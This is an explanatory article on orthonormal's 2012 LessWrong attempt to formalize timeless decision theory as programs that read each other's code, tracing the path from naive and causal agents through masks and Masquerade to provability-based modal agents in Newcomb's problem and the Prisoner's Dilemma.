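# orthonormal's formalization of timeless decision theory by source-code substitution

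## The program tournament and the first use of substitution

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed as an alternative to standard philosophical accounts. Under TDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the computation it is running. In spring 2012, a writer who posts as orthonormal on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making, tried to turn the theory into a program that could play games against other programs. The program works out how its opponent would respond if simpler code replaced the program's own. It then imitates the simpler code that does best, provided it can prove that the opponent will respond to the program as it would to that code.

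Orthonormal's attempt at a formalization spans four posts. *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer* (2012), published on 13 March, introduces the subject informally. *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I* (2012) followed on 24 March, Part II on 6 April, and Part III, which contains the TDT program, on 14 April. Parts I and II set up the tournament and use substitution in a more limited way than Part III does, which yields the classical theory that TDT was meant to beat.

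### Newcomb's problem and the copy

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in which Omega, an honest and very accurate predictor, presents a player with two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Omega put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing the player does now can change the contents.

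Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines it as a theory that evaluates an act by its expected utility, counting only how outcomes depend causally on the act. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 more, so it dominates one-boxing. Omega foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the CDT agent gets $1,000, while a one-boxer gets $1 million.

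A commenter under Part I imagined a committed causal theorist replying that this result shows a rigged game rather than a failure of CDT, since Omega happens to reward irrationality and some other conceivable Omega might punish people for abandoning CDT. In the Primer, orthonormal had already argued that the game is fair because the payoff depends only on the act Omega foresees, not on the reasoning behind it. The puzzle also doesn't require a perfect predictor. If Omega is right nine times in ten, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000.

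The Prisoner's Dilemma raises the same difficulty without a superhuman predictor. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the Primer's version, they get 50 each if both cooperate and 30 each if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 70 and the other gets 10. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so a CDT agent defects. If the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, both will make the same move, so each will get either 50 or 30. The CDT agent still defects and gets 30, even if it can prove that the two moves will match, because its own move does not cause the copy's.

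Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* derives the opposite answers, one-boxing and mutual cooperation, from an extension of causal networks. The Primer sets a broader standard for any replacement of CDT. The replacement should be at least as easy to formalize as CDT and give answers at least as good. It should one-box, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it should reach mutual cooperation with some opponents where CDT ends in mutual defection, never cooperate with a defector, and arguably defect against a player who would cooperate regardless. It should also be reasonably simple and do all this without special rules for particular problems, a condition that is important in Part II.

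### The rules

Real decisions involve complications, such as unreliable memory, that have little to do with these puzzles. orthonormal removed these complications by imagining a tournament between programs. A programmer submits one program, X, which plays a game G against another program, Y, in each round. X outputs one of its moves x1, …, xn and Y outputs one of y1, …, ym. G, also a program, computes both payoffs from the two outputs alone: U for X's programmer and V for Y's.

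X and Y can read each other's source code and the code of G. They keep no memory between rounds and cannot rewrite themselves. Both have access to random numbers, so they can randomize their moves. Most opponents come from programmers who also want prizes, but the organisers may add test cases, such as a program that always cooperates or a version of Newcomb's predictor. There are plenty of prizes, so X's programmer gains nothing by making others lose and wants only the highest expected payoff per round.

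X may also meet exact copies of itself, and it cannot determine whether it is the original or a copy. The programmer gets nothing from the copies' winnings. If the programmer collected both payoffs, the copy case would be trivial, because the programmer would want X to cooperate.

One reader objected that no program can be the right entry in such a contest, because for any recommended decision procedure D, a rival can write an opponent that defects against D and cooperates with everyone else. In reply, orthonormal pointed out that such an opponent is not designed to maximize its own stated payoffs. This answer is reasonable, but it limits the claim that a program "beats CDT" to contests against simple fixed programs and opponents designed to maximize their payoffs.

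All the entries orthonormal considers share two components. One is a default move taken from a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies (possibly random) such that neither player would gain by switching alone. Every game in the tournament has at least one such equilibrium. Playing an equilibrium strategy protects X from exploitation, but it can miss opportunities. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, but throwing Paper is better against an opponent who always throws Rock.

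To spot such an opponent, X needs the other component, an inference module, which tries to prove statements about other programs and answers true, false or unknown. An automated theorem prover with a time limit would work. The posts assume that the module is valid, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer. But it must sometimes answer "unknown", because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the halting problem both imply that no program can correctly deduce the output of every other program. This is a real possibility in the tournament, where X may be trying to predict Y while Y is trying to predict X.

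### Why the naive program fails

The obvious way to use an inference module is to have it deduce the payoff of each move directly. In what orthonormal calls naive decision theory, X tries to prove a statement of the form "if X outputs xi, then U = ui" for each move xi. If it proves one for every move, it outputs the move with the largest ui. Otherwise it plays the Nash equilibrium. The worst case appears to be the equilibrium payoff.

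Consider a one-player game that pays $1 for output a and $10 for output b. X ought to prove both of those facts and output b. But the following run is just as consistent:

1. X proves "X outputs a".
2. X proves "if X outputs a, then U = 1".
3. X proves "if X outputs b, then U = 0".
4. X compares 1 with 0 and outputs a.

The second line correctly describes the game. The third line is true given the first, even though it looks false. In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, and the first line implies that X does not output b. The third line would also be true with any other number in place of 0. The final step then makes the first line true as well. X has proved no falsehood, yet it has taken $1 over $10. The third line is a spurious counterfactual, an "if I do this, I get that" statement that is provable only because the agent does not do it. Spurious counterfactuals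 can arise only for moves that X rejects, so X never gets an outcome that contradicts them.

Löb's theorem explains how X could prove its own output before choosing. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, state it for any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If the system proves "if S is provable, then S", it proves S. The system can therefore prove "if S is provable, then S" only for statements it already proves, although one might expect it to trust its own proofs and accept the implication for every S.

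Suppose that X's inference module looks first for a proof of "if X outputs b, then U = 0", and that X outputs a as soon as the module finds one. If a proof exists, the module will find it, X will output a, and the statement will be true because X does not output b. This argument can be formalized using X's code, so the formal system proves "if the statement is provable, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, the system then proves the statement itself. The module finds the proof, and X takes the dollar. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, used similar reasoning to show that a valid but malicious inference module can make the naive program choose a worse action. Another LessWrong user, gRR, showed that malicious code in the game can do the same to a naive program with a good module.

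Löb's theorem also implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Let S be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then "if S is provable, then S" means that the system never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that it is consistent. If the system proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

The limit matters for programs that reason about what other programs will fail to prove. Barasz and colleagues give an example with DefectBot, the program that always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it cannot prove that PA contains no proof of DefectBot cooperating, since that would prove PA consistent. The stronger system PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove that no such proof exists.

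Part I discusses three quick repairs to the naive program. One is to forbid X from deducing its own output, but X might prove the same fact as a statement about numbers that encode X, and no program can recognize every such encoding. Another relies on genuine proofs being simpler and so turning up first, but the results of Slepnev and gRR show that this is not guaranteed.

The third repair is more promising. X proves statements about how Y would respond to each move, then looks up the payoffs in a table that it trusts. Orthonormal could not see how Y would exploit this version in a plain Prisoner's Dilemma, but X depends on being given a correct table. X could also still find spurious statements about Y, and so two-box or defect against its copy. Commenters discussed another option, associated with Vladimir Nesov, in which X immediately makes any move that it proves it will not make. A consistent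 X could then never prove that it will not make a given move, which removes the source of the problem. Part II uses a different approach.

### Fixed outputs in the game's code

The remedy in Part II is to rely only on deductions that do not depend on what X finally does. X first uses this approach to calculate the payoffs. For each pair of moves, X takes the code of G, substitutes xi for X's output and yj for Y's, and works out the result. In the dollar game, substituting b gives 10. This calculation does not rely on the premise "X outputs b", which could turn out false, so it cannot produce a spurious counterfactual.

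With the payoffs in hand, X proceeds as follows:

1. Try to deduce the move that Y really makes in this round, when Y reads X's real code.
2. If the deduction succeeds, output the best reply to that move.
3. If it fails, output the default Nash equilibrium move.

Some circularity remains because Y may base its move on X's code, but it does no harm here. The inference module is valid, so the move X deduces for Y is the one Y will play. X can then look up the payoff of each possible reply in the table, whichever reply it goes on to make.

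The resulting program plays optimally against any opponent that ignores X's code, as long as the module can deduce that opponent's move. It also plays optimally in zero-sum games. Part II guarantees more generally that either X gets at least its payoff in the equilibrium that is worst for X, or Y gets no more than its own payoff in that equilibrium. Y can therefore push X below that level but cannot gain by doing so. A stubborn variant abandons its default only when the best reply has a higher payoff than the default equilibrium. It holds out for good deals in coordination games, but it can end up with nothing against an opponent that always plays the other equilibrium's move.

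This program is an instance of CDT because it compares all of X's moves against a single fixed move by Y. Y may well compute its move by reading X's code, but the deduced yj does not change when X considers a different xi. The encyclopedia defines CDT more broadly and does not mention opponents. In the tournament, though, X's output has no causal effect on Y's, so causal reasoning requires holding Y's move fixed.

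In the posts, orthonormal rewrote Newcomb's problem as a two-player game N. X outputs 1 to one-box or 2 to two-box. Omega becomes a program P, which also outputs 1 or 2 and earns a reward for matching X, so the predictor is also a player maximizing its own payoff. P outputs 1 if it can prove that X will one-box, and otherwise 2. The posts assign X a payoff of 100 for one-boxing when P predicts it and 1 for two-boxing when P predicts that. The other two payoffs are implied by the story, in which the opaque box is worth 100 or nothing and the clear box always adds 1. X gets 0 for one-boxing when P predicts two-boxing, and 101 for two-boxing when P predicts one-boxing.

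| X's payoff in N | P outputs 1 | P outputs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X outputs 1 (one-boxes) | 100 | 0 (implied) |
| X outputs 2 (two-boxes) | 101 (implied) | 1 |

In N, the CDT program X always outputs 2. If X deduces P's output, its best reply is 2 in either case, which yields 101 if P outputs 1. If X deduces nothing, it plays its equilibrium move, and the only equilibrium has both programs outputting 2. P therefore cannot prove that X one-boxes, and X gets 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is likewise the best reply to either move and the only equilibrium, so X defects against its own copy and each gets 30. A better theorem prover would not help, because X already has the right payoffs and, when its deduction succeeds, the right prediction.

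### CliqueBot

A simple extra rule fixes the copy case by making X cooperate if G is a Prisoner's Dilemma and Y's code is identical to X's. A program that cooperates only with opponents whose code is identical to its own is called a CliqueBot. The idea predates these posts, and Barasz and colleagues trace it to Howard and McAfee, and then to Tennenholtz, who observed that a pair of CliqueBots is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which each player chooses a program to submit. Game theorists call this setting program equilibrium and still study it, as AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) shows. In that interview, Daniel Filan recalls a similar tournament in which many entrants looked for a string of characters that by itself signalled cooperation.

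CliqueBot never cooperates with a defector and does better than CDT against its copy, but it is very fragile. Two CliqueBots that encode programs as numbers in different ways would defect against each other, although they use the same idea. Part II tries a looser rule that also covers different but equivalent code, but even this rule has to be chosen carefully. Suppose X cooperated whenever it could prove that its output equals Y's. Against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, the outputs are equal exactly when X cooperates. If X could prove that it cooperates, it would cooperate, so by Löb's theorem it can prove this. X therefore cooperates and gets 50, when defecting would have given it 70.

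A careful version avoids that mistake and meets the Primer's first three demands, and adding a rule for Newcomb-like games would satisfy the fourth. But orthonormal rejected the approach as a collection of ad hoc exceptions. The rule produces cooperation with a copy because the programmer wrote it in, and it offers no guidance on harder cases such as three-player games. It also misses chances to cooperate, since other programs that improve on CDT can cooperate with one another but not with this one. Instead, orthonormal wanted a general procedure that would produce both one-boxing and cooperation with a copy, and Part II closes by proposing to substitute for X's code in the input that Y receives.

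## Part III: replacing the agent's code in what the opponent reads

Each program in the tournament takes two inputs, the code of the game G and the code of its opponent. When Y plays X, it computes Y(code G, code X). The CDT program tries to deduce the result of that computation and holds it fixed while comparing its own moves. In Part III, X instead deduces Y(code G, code A), which is what Y would output if its second input were the code of some simpler program A. X then pairs that output with A's move.

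The substitution changes only Y's input and leaves Y's own code as it is, including any copy of X's code it contains. Suppose Y stores a copy of X and cooperates only with programs that match it. If X puts A in the input, Y compares A with the stored copy, finds a mismatch and defects.

A commenter under Part II had proposed a broader substitution. X would look for its own code wherever it occurs inside Y, replace that code's output with a variable a, and solve for the value of a with the highest payoff. In the Newcomb game N, a good predictor P matches X, so P's output also becomes a. X gets 100 if a is 1 and 1 if a is 2, so it one-boxes. Against an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both moves become a, and X cooperates. This is close to TDT as Yudkowsky conceived it, which treats the decision as the abstract computation behind the agent's choice. Here, the variable a represents that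 computation everywhere.

The commenter assumed that Part III would take this route, but Part III replaces X's code only in Y's input. The broader substitution would require X to recognize its own code inside another program, which is not always possible. The commenter also noted that random numbers can make the substitution invalid, presumably because two runs of the same code may then give different outputs. Changing Y's input requires no search, because the tournament rules already fix where the opponent's code goes.

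### Imitating a constant program

The simplest programs to put in the input are constant ones. A1 always outputs x1, A2 always outputs x2, and so on. In orthonormal's first attempt, "Not Quite Timeless Decision Theory", X deduces how Y would respond to each of these programs, calculates the payoff each would get, and outputs the move of the one with the highest payoff.

In N, A1 always one-boxes and A2 always two-boxes. Both are so simple that any competent P can deduce what they do. P therefore outputs 1 when it reads A1 and 2 when it reads A2. If X's inference module is also good enough, X deduces both responses and compares two payoffs:

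- A1 one-boxes and P predicts it, so u1 = 100.
- A2 two-boxes and P predicts it, so u2 = 1.

X one-boxes. The comparison doesn't include the payoff of 101, which comes from two-boxing when P has predicted one-boxing, because no constant program gets that payoff from P.

The calculation also avoids spurious counterfactuals, because "P outputs 1 when it reads A1" is true whatever X does. If P can follow this reasoning in X's code, it will predict one-boxing and fill the opaque box, so X will receive the 100.

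However, Not Quite TDT fails against a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Part III scores mutual defection as 1 and cooperating with a defector as 0. For illustration, this example assumes that mutual cooperation is worth 2 and defecting against a cooperator is worth 3. Not Quite TDT defects against CooperateBot, because 3 is more than 2, and against DefectBot, because 1 is more than 0. When it faces a copy of itself, it therefore deduces that the copy would defect against both bots. Cooperating seems to earn 0 and defecting 1, so it defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating.

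X can also one-box without being rewarded. Suppose P can work out what A1 and A2 do but not what X does, which is plausible because X is more complicated than either. X still calculates a payoff of 100 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so it one-boxes. P finds no proof that X one-boxes, so it outputs 2 and leaves the opaque box empty. X gets 0, the worst payoff in the game. X's deductions about A1 and A2 were correct, but it had no grounds for assuming that P would treat X the same way as A1.

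### The sanity check

To handle the weak predictor, orthonormal adds another deduction before X commits to a move. After finding the best constant program, X puts its own code back into Y's input and tries to prove that Y's response to the real X would give X at least the payoff calculated for the constant program. Orthonormal calls this a sanity check. If it succeeds, X makes the constant program's move; otherwise, X plays its default Nash equilibrium move.

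In N, the check amounts to proving that P outputs 1 when it reads X. If P is too weak to predict X, P outputs 2, so X finds no such proof. X then falls back on two-boxing and gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by one-boxing. If P is powerful enough, and X can deduce that it is, X one-boxes and gets 100. The check also restores the CDT program's guarantee against exploitation.

The check makes no difference when X plays against a copy of itself. The copy still defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, so X still calculates that imitating DefectBot is better. The check either confirms that the copy will defect, or fails and leaves X with its default, which is also to defect. A better check cannot help while X has only constant programs to choose from, because a copy that can predict CooperateBot's move gains nothing by cooperating with it.

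### Masks that respond to the opponent

Part III therefore lets X imitate programs whose move depends on what they predict the opponent will do. For each function f that assigns one of X's moves to each of Y's moves, the program A_f tries to deduce what Y will output when Y reads A_f. If it deduces yj, it outputs f(yj). In later posts orthonormal calls simple agents of this kind masks. If X has n possible moves and Y has m, there are n^m masks, which gives 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 27 in Rock, Paper, Scissors.

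The constant programs are masks whose f gives the same reply to everything. The predictor P is also a mask, since it is meant to output 1 in response to 1 and 2 in response to 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equivalent mask is a FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and otherwise defects. The remaining mask, AntiFairBot, defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and otherwise cooperates.

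The table gives the payoff each mask would receive against each of three opponents, on the same scale of 0 to 3. The copy in the last column runs the full Part III program.

| Mask | f(C) | f(D) | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against a copy of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DefectBot | D | D | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | C | D | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| AntiFairBot | D | C | 3 | 0 | 0 |

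Against CooperateBot, the two best masks defect and get 3. Against DefectBot, the two best masks also defect and get 1. The full program therefore defects against either opponent, which determines the first two entries in the last column. A copy of X that reads CooperateBot's code defects, so the mask gets 0. A copy that reads DefectBot's code also defects, so the mask gets 1.

FairBot does better because it puts the copy in the position of a player facing Omega. If the copy cooperates, FairBot predicts this and cooperates, and the copy gets 2. If the copy defects, FairBot defects too, and the copy gets 1. The copy therefore cooperates, for the same reason it one-boxes in N. AntiFairBot would get 3 if the copy cooperated, but the copy gets 0 by cooperating with AntiFairBot and 3 by defecting, so it defects and AntiFairBot gets 0. FairBot's 2 is the highest figure in the column, so X's best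 option against its copy is now to cooperate.

### The full program

With these masks, the Part III program works as follows:

1. Calculate the payoffs for every pair of moves from the code of G.
2. For each mask A_f, try to deduce what A_f outputs against Y and what Y outputs when it reads A_f. Call X's payoff from that pair of moves u_f.
3. Choose the mask with the highest u_f.
4. Run the sanity check by trying to prove that A_f's move, paired with Y's output when Y reads X's real code, gives X at least u_f.
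5. If the proof succeeds, output the move that A_f makes against Y. Otherwise, output the default Nash equilibrium move.

Y's input is the mask's code in step 2 and X's own code in step 4. Without step 4, an opponent could exploit X by cooperating when it reads FairBot and defecting when it reads X. X would calculate a payoff of 2, imitate FairBot's cooperation and get 0.

Always taking the largest u_f also keeps the search small. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Y can cooperate or defect against each of the four masks, so there are 16 possible response patterns. A program that chose its move based on Y's pattern could assign either move to each pattern, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, such programs. In the comments, orthonormal pointed out that X only needs to examine the four masks and doesn't have to compare these larger programs.

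Orthonormal sketched how X would perform with a sufficiently powerful inference module. X plays optimally when Y ignores its opponent's code, because one of the constant masks is then the best possible program. It handles zero-sum games as the CDT program does. In N, the most successful masks all one-box, so X one-boxes if P predicts well enough to pass the sanity check. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, X is supposed to cooperate with its copy.

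### The argument for cooperation with a copy

When Y is a copy of X, the table shows only that cooperation is the best outcome X could hope for. Both must still pass the sanity check at the same time. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it might seem that both would fall back on defection.

Löb's theorem is meant to prevent this. Suppose X and Y have both chosen FairBot as the mask to imitate, so each is looking for a payoff of at least 2 from cooperating. Let S be the statement that X checks: FairBot's move, paired with Y's output when Y reads X, gives X at least 2. Since FairBot cooperates here, and cooperating with a defector pays 0, S is true exactly when Y cooperates with X. Let T be the corresponding statement that Y checks, which is true exactly when X cooperates with Y. The argument then runs:

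1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. X finds the proof, passes its sanity check and cooperates.
3. Since X cooperates, T is true.
4. Y passes its own sanity check and cooperates.
5. Since Y cooperates, S is true.

These steps establish "if S is provable, then S". If the formal system can prove that implication, then by Löb's theorem it also proves S. The supposition in the first step therefore holds, and both programs cooperate. Orthonormal compared this to a useful self-fulfilling prophecy. In the naive program, the same theorem had led to a worse result for X.

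A reader objected to the fourth step because Y needs a proof of T, and the third step shows only that T is true. Orthonormal replied that the argument works. A formal system can check proofs, so if S has a proof, the system can also prove that this proof exists and that X's search will reach it. It can therefore prove that X cooperates.

That link assumes that X keeps searching for long enough. With a time limit, X might give up before it reaches a proof that does exist. Vladimir Nesov supplied a footnote with three ways around this, each with a cost:

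- X could consult an oracle that always knows whether a statement is provable, but then the players would no longer be algorithms.
- The programmer could work out how long the shortest proof of S can be and give X enough time to find it, which requires further mathematics.
- X could search forever, but then it would never make a move in many games.

Neither program ever compares the other's code with its own. S and T concern only the programs' outputs, so the argument, unlike CliqueBot's rule, would also work if two programmers had written the same procedure in different ways. Barasz and colleagues later required that their own agents also be able to cooperate without identical source code. Those agents never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

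Newcomb's problem has the same circular structure. P outputs 1 if it can prove that X one-boxes, and X one-boxes if it can prove that P outputs 1. The same use of Löb's theorem allows X to pass its sanity check against a powerful P.

### Masks as deals

Orthonormal also described the program in terms of bargaining. Each mask represents a deal of the form "if I deduce that you're doing this, I'll do that". X works out which deals Y would accept, picks the one that is best for X, and keeps its side of the deal if the sanity check shows that Y will keep Y's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot's deal is to cooperate if it deduces that Y will cooperate. CooperateBot cooperates unconditionally, so Y can defect against it and still get its cooperation.

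On this reading, X can outperform CDT because some deals are better for both players than any Nash equilibrium. The program in Part III accepts only the deal it ranks highest, so two agents that rank different deals highest may fail to agree. Orthonormal thought the account matched Yudkowsky's description of TDT, in which the agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if its opponent would one-box with the agent in the role of Omega.

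Orthonormal considered one thing new compared with existing game theory: the players propose and accept deals by predicting each other, without exchanging messages or needing outside means of binding themselves. One commenter found this misleading, since handing over complete source code is far more communication than game theorists usually imagine. Each player could run the other's code and converse with it. Orthonormal accepted the point but argued that exchanging code is sometimes more feasible than talking. The example came from the economist Robin Hanson, who worries that settlers spreading through space will race to burn up shared resources. Because signals travel no faster than light, anyone who saw a distant group defect would see it too late to respond, but the groups might have exchanged code beforehand. The objection still limits the claim, since X can do without negotiation only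 because it already has an accurate copy of the program that will decide Y's move.

Part III now opens with a warning from orthonormal that its main result is flawed as written. The Löb argument begins after both programs have chosen FairBot. The programs cannot prove that they will make that choice, because they would have to prove that certain proof searches fail. Orthonormal at first considered the flaw fatal but later found a fix.

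## The gap in the cooperation proof and its repair

Even if a proof of cooperation exists, X may stop searching before it finds one. Nesov's footnote to Part III gives three remedies, but only working out how long the shortest proof can be and letting X search that far suits a tournament between programs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) later supplied mathematics of this kind, a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed. Barasz and colleagues point out that, with such a theorem, two FairBots cooperate even if each checks only proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough.

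A longer search does nothing about the larger fault in Part III, which concerns a statement that the system cannot prove at any length.

### Proving that a search fails

Over the summer of 2012, orthonormal discussed the Part III program with other researchers, and the cooperation proof failed when they tried to formalize it. Orthonormal decided that the program should no longer be called TDT and renamed it Masquerade, after the masks it tries on.

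The fault already appears when Masquerade plays FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if it proves that Masquerade will cooperate, and Masquerade's move depends on which mask earns the most. FairBot therefore has to prove that a cooperative mask earns the most. It can easily prove that the CooperateBot and FairBot masks both reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and earn 2. But it must also prove that the DefectBot mask does not earn 3, which would happen if FairBot cooperated with DefectBot.

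FairBot defects against DefectBot by default, because its search for a proof of cooperation finds nothing. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that this search fails. PA cannot prove that, because it would then prove its own consistency. So FairBot cannot predict which mask Masquerade will choose, and it defects against Masquerade. The argument that Masquerade cooperates with a copy of itself also fails, because it requires Masquerade to prove that the copy would cooperate with the FairBot mask.

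A FairBot with a much stronger prover could resolve this by checking every proof that Masquerade might find. But Masquerade must also reason about its copy, whose prover is as strong as its own. Orthonormal tried using a weak prover to compare the masks and a strong one for everything else. This version cooperates with FairBot but not with itself, because the weak prover cannot prove that Masquerade and FairBot cooperate.

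Another idea was to have programs act on the first proof they find. A system cannot prove that an unlimited search will find nothing, but it can prove that a particular proof comes first in a fixed order, since only finitely many proofs come before it. This requires every search to find a proof, and the AntiFairBot mask violates that condition.

Suppose AntiFairBot, which defects exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates, plays a FairBot whose prover is equally strong. If FairBot proved that AntiFairBot cooperates, FairBot would cooperate. AntiFairBot would then prove this and defect, so FairBot would have proved a falsehood. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects. Since FairBot defects, AntiFairBot finds no proof that FairBot cooperates, so AntiFairBot cooperates and gets 0. Both moves result from failed proof searches, and only a stronger prover can establish them. Masquerade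 would need such a prover to rule out AntiFairBot as its best mask against FairBot, but then FairBot could no longer prove which mask Masquerade picks.

Dropping AntiFairBot loses little, because orthonormal saw no realistic opponent against which it beats both FairBot and DefectBot. But Masquerade still needs those two masks, and the game between them caused the trouble. FairBot could instead look for proofs of both its opponent's cooperation and its opponent's defection, and copy whichever move it proves first. This version can prove that it defects against DefectBot. But it may also defect against itself, because Löb's theorem can now produce a self-fulfilling proof of defection as well as one of cooperation.

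In the comments, orthonormal tried giving the search for a proof of cooperation a long head start. Two such FairBots would cooperate, but the argument for cooperation between Masquerade and this FairBot still failed because a proof that Masquerade cooperates no longer guaranteed that FairBot would cooperate. FairBot might already have found a shorter proof that Masquerade defects.

### The repaired Masquerade

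Later in 2012, after orthonormal had publicly given up on the approach, a further attempt succeeded. It uses a sequence of proof systems that extends beyond PA and PA+1. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Each system can therefore prove the consistency of those below it, but not its own. The programs consult the systems in order, up to a fixed level that must be PA+4 or higher.

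The new FairBot first searches for proofs in PA. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If it finds neither, it repeats the search in the next system up, and it defects if it runs out of systems. Because FairBot checks for cooperation first in each system, two FairBots find the proof in PA that they both cooperate.

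The new Masquerade uses only the DefectBot and FairBot masks. Against an opponent Y in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it works as follows:

1. For each mask, go up the ladder until some system proves what the mask and Y do against each other.
2. Choose the mask with the higher payoff.
3. If that payoff is no better than mutual defection, defect.
4. Otherwise, go up the ladder again, looking for a proof that Y makes the same move against Masquerade's real code as it makes against the mask. If there is one, output the mask's move. If not, defect.

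The table shows the payoff of each mask, on the earlier scale of 0 to 3, and the system that proves it.

| Opponent | DefectBot mask | FairBot mask | Sanity check | Masquerade's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 (PA) | 1 (PA+1) | Not needed | Defect |
| CooperateBot | 3 (PA) | 2 (PA) | PA | Defect |
| FairBot | 1 (PA+1) | 2 (PA) | PA+3 | Cooperate |
| Masquerade | 1 (PA+3) | 2 (PA+3) | PA+4 | Cooperate |

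Against DefectBot, both masks end in mutual defection. Proving this for the FairBot mask requires PA+1, because FairBot searches for a proof of cooperation before it searches for a proof of defection, and PA+1 can prove that the first search found nothing in PA. Since neither mask improves on mutual defection, Masquerade defects without a sanity check.

CooperateBot's move is obvious in PA. Masquerade picks the DefectBot mask, confirms that CooperateBot will cooperate with Masquerade too, and defects.

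The FairBot mask is better against FairBot. PA+2 can prove that Masquerade's search returns the payoffs in the table, because it can prove that PA and PA+1 prove nothing to the contrary. PA+3 can therefore prove that Masquerade reaches the sanity check and that it will cooperate if it finds a proof of FairBot's cooperation. FairBot likewise searches for a proof that Masquerade cooperates.

Benja Fallenstein, a commenter who later co-authored the paper by Barasz and colleagues, gave a short proof that such a circle ends in cooperation. Let A be "FairBot cooperates with Masquerade" and B be "Masquerade cooperates with FairBot". If A is provable, then B is true, and if B is provable, then A is true. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true. The system has therefore proved "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B", and by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B". This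 version avoids the step that a reader questioned in Part III because it starts with proofs of both statements and never infers that a statement is provable because it is true.

When Masquerade plays a copy of itself, PA+3 proves how the copy responds to each mask. PA+4 can show that each program's search returns those results and that both programs reach the sanity check with the FairBot mask. A similar circle then leads both to cooperate. Adding CooperateBot as a third mask would make no difference, since it gets the worst payoff against a copy of Masquerade. Orthonormal left it out only to avoid proving several easy lemmas.

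### How PA+3 rules out contrary proofs

Lemma 8 of orthonormal's proof, the argument about FairBot and Masquerade, met an objection. FairBot goes up the ladder and acts on the first proof it finds, so a PA+3 proof that Masquerade cooperates makes FairBot cooperate only if FairBot has not already found a proof in PA, PA+1 or PA+2 that Masquerade defects. An argument in PA+3 has to rule out such an earlier proof. PA+3 proves everything those systems prove, so the earlier proof would make PA+3 inconsistent, but an argument in PA+3 cannot assume that PA+3 is consistent. Orthonormal called this "a real problem". The same difficulty had defeated the head start.

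Fallenstein solved it with an argument inside PA+3. Suppose that PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot defects against Masquerade. Then:

1. FairBot would have cooperated if it had reached the proof in PA+3. It must have stopped earlier, at a proof in PA+2 or below that Masquerade defects.
2. PA+3 has the axiom that PA+2 is consistent, and in this case that is enough to show that the earlier proof is correct. So Masquerade does defect.
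3. Masquerade would have cooperated if PA+3 had proved that FairBot cooperates. So PA+3 does not prove this.
4. An inconsistent system proves every statement. There is a statement that PA+3 does not prove, so PA+3 is consistent.
5. But PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates and also, since it includes PA+2, that Masquerade defects. So PA+3 is inconsistent.

The last two steps contradict each other, so FairBot must cooperate. The proof in PA+3 doesn't need to assume that PA+3 is consistent, because this follows from the supposition that FairBot defects. Orthonormal worked through the argument and accepted it.

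The repair brings back one of the drawbacks in Nesov's footnote. No program can always determine whether PA+3 proves a given statement, so the agents need oracles to run exactly as written. Orthonormal regarded the ladder as a convenient stand-in for limits on proof length. If a statement has no proof shorter than N steps, PA can prove this by checking the candidates, in a proof no longer than C^N for some constant C. A search with an exponentially higher limit can therefore replace the next system up. Orthonormal intended to write up that version with a bounded Löb's theorem.

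### Modal agents and PrudentBot

The next advance came from a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, held in Berkeley in April 2013. The resulting paper, by Barasz and colleagues, replaced Masquerade with a much simpler program. Orthonormal, one of the paper's six authors, announced it on LessWrong under the name Patrick LaVictoire and mentioned having written the earlier post about Masquerade.

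The paper studies what it calls modal agents. Such an agent chooses its move solely by whether certain statements are provable. These statements concern the opponent's moves against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. More precisely, X is a modal agent if there are simpler modal agents Y1, …, Yn and a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z:

X(Z) = C if and only if φ(Z(X) = C, Z(Y1) = C, …, Z(Yn) = C)

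Z(X) = C means that Z cooperates when it reads X's code. The formula φ may use a statement about Z only inside a provability claim. For FairBot, φ is "PA proves that Z(X) = C", and the list of simpler agents is empty. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats two programs differently if their code differs, even when they provably always make the same moves.

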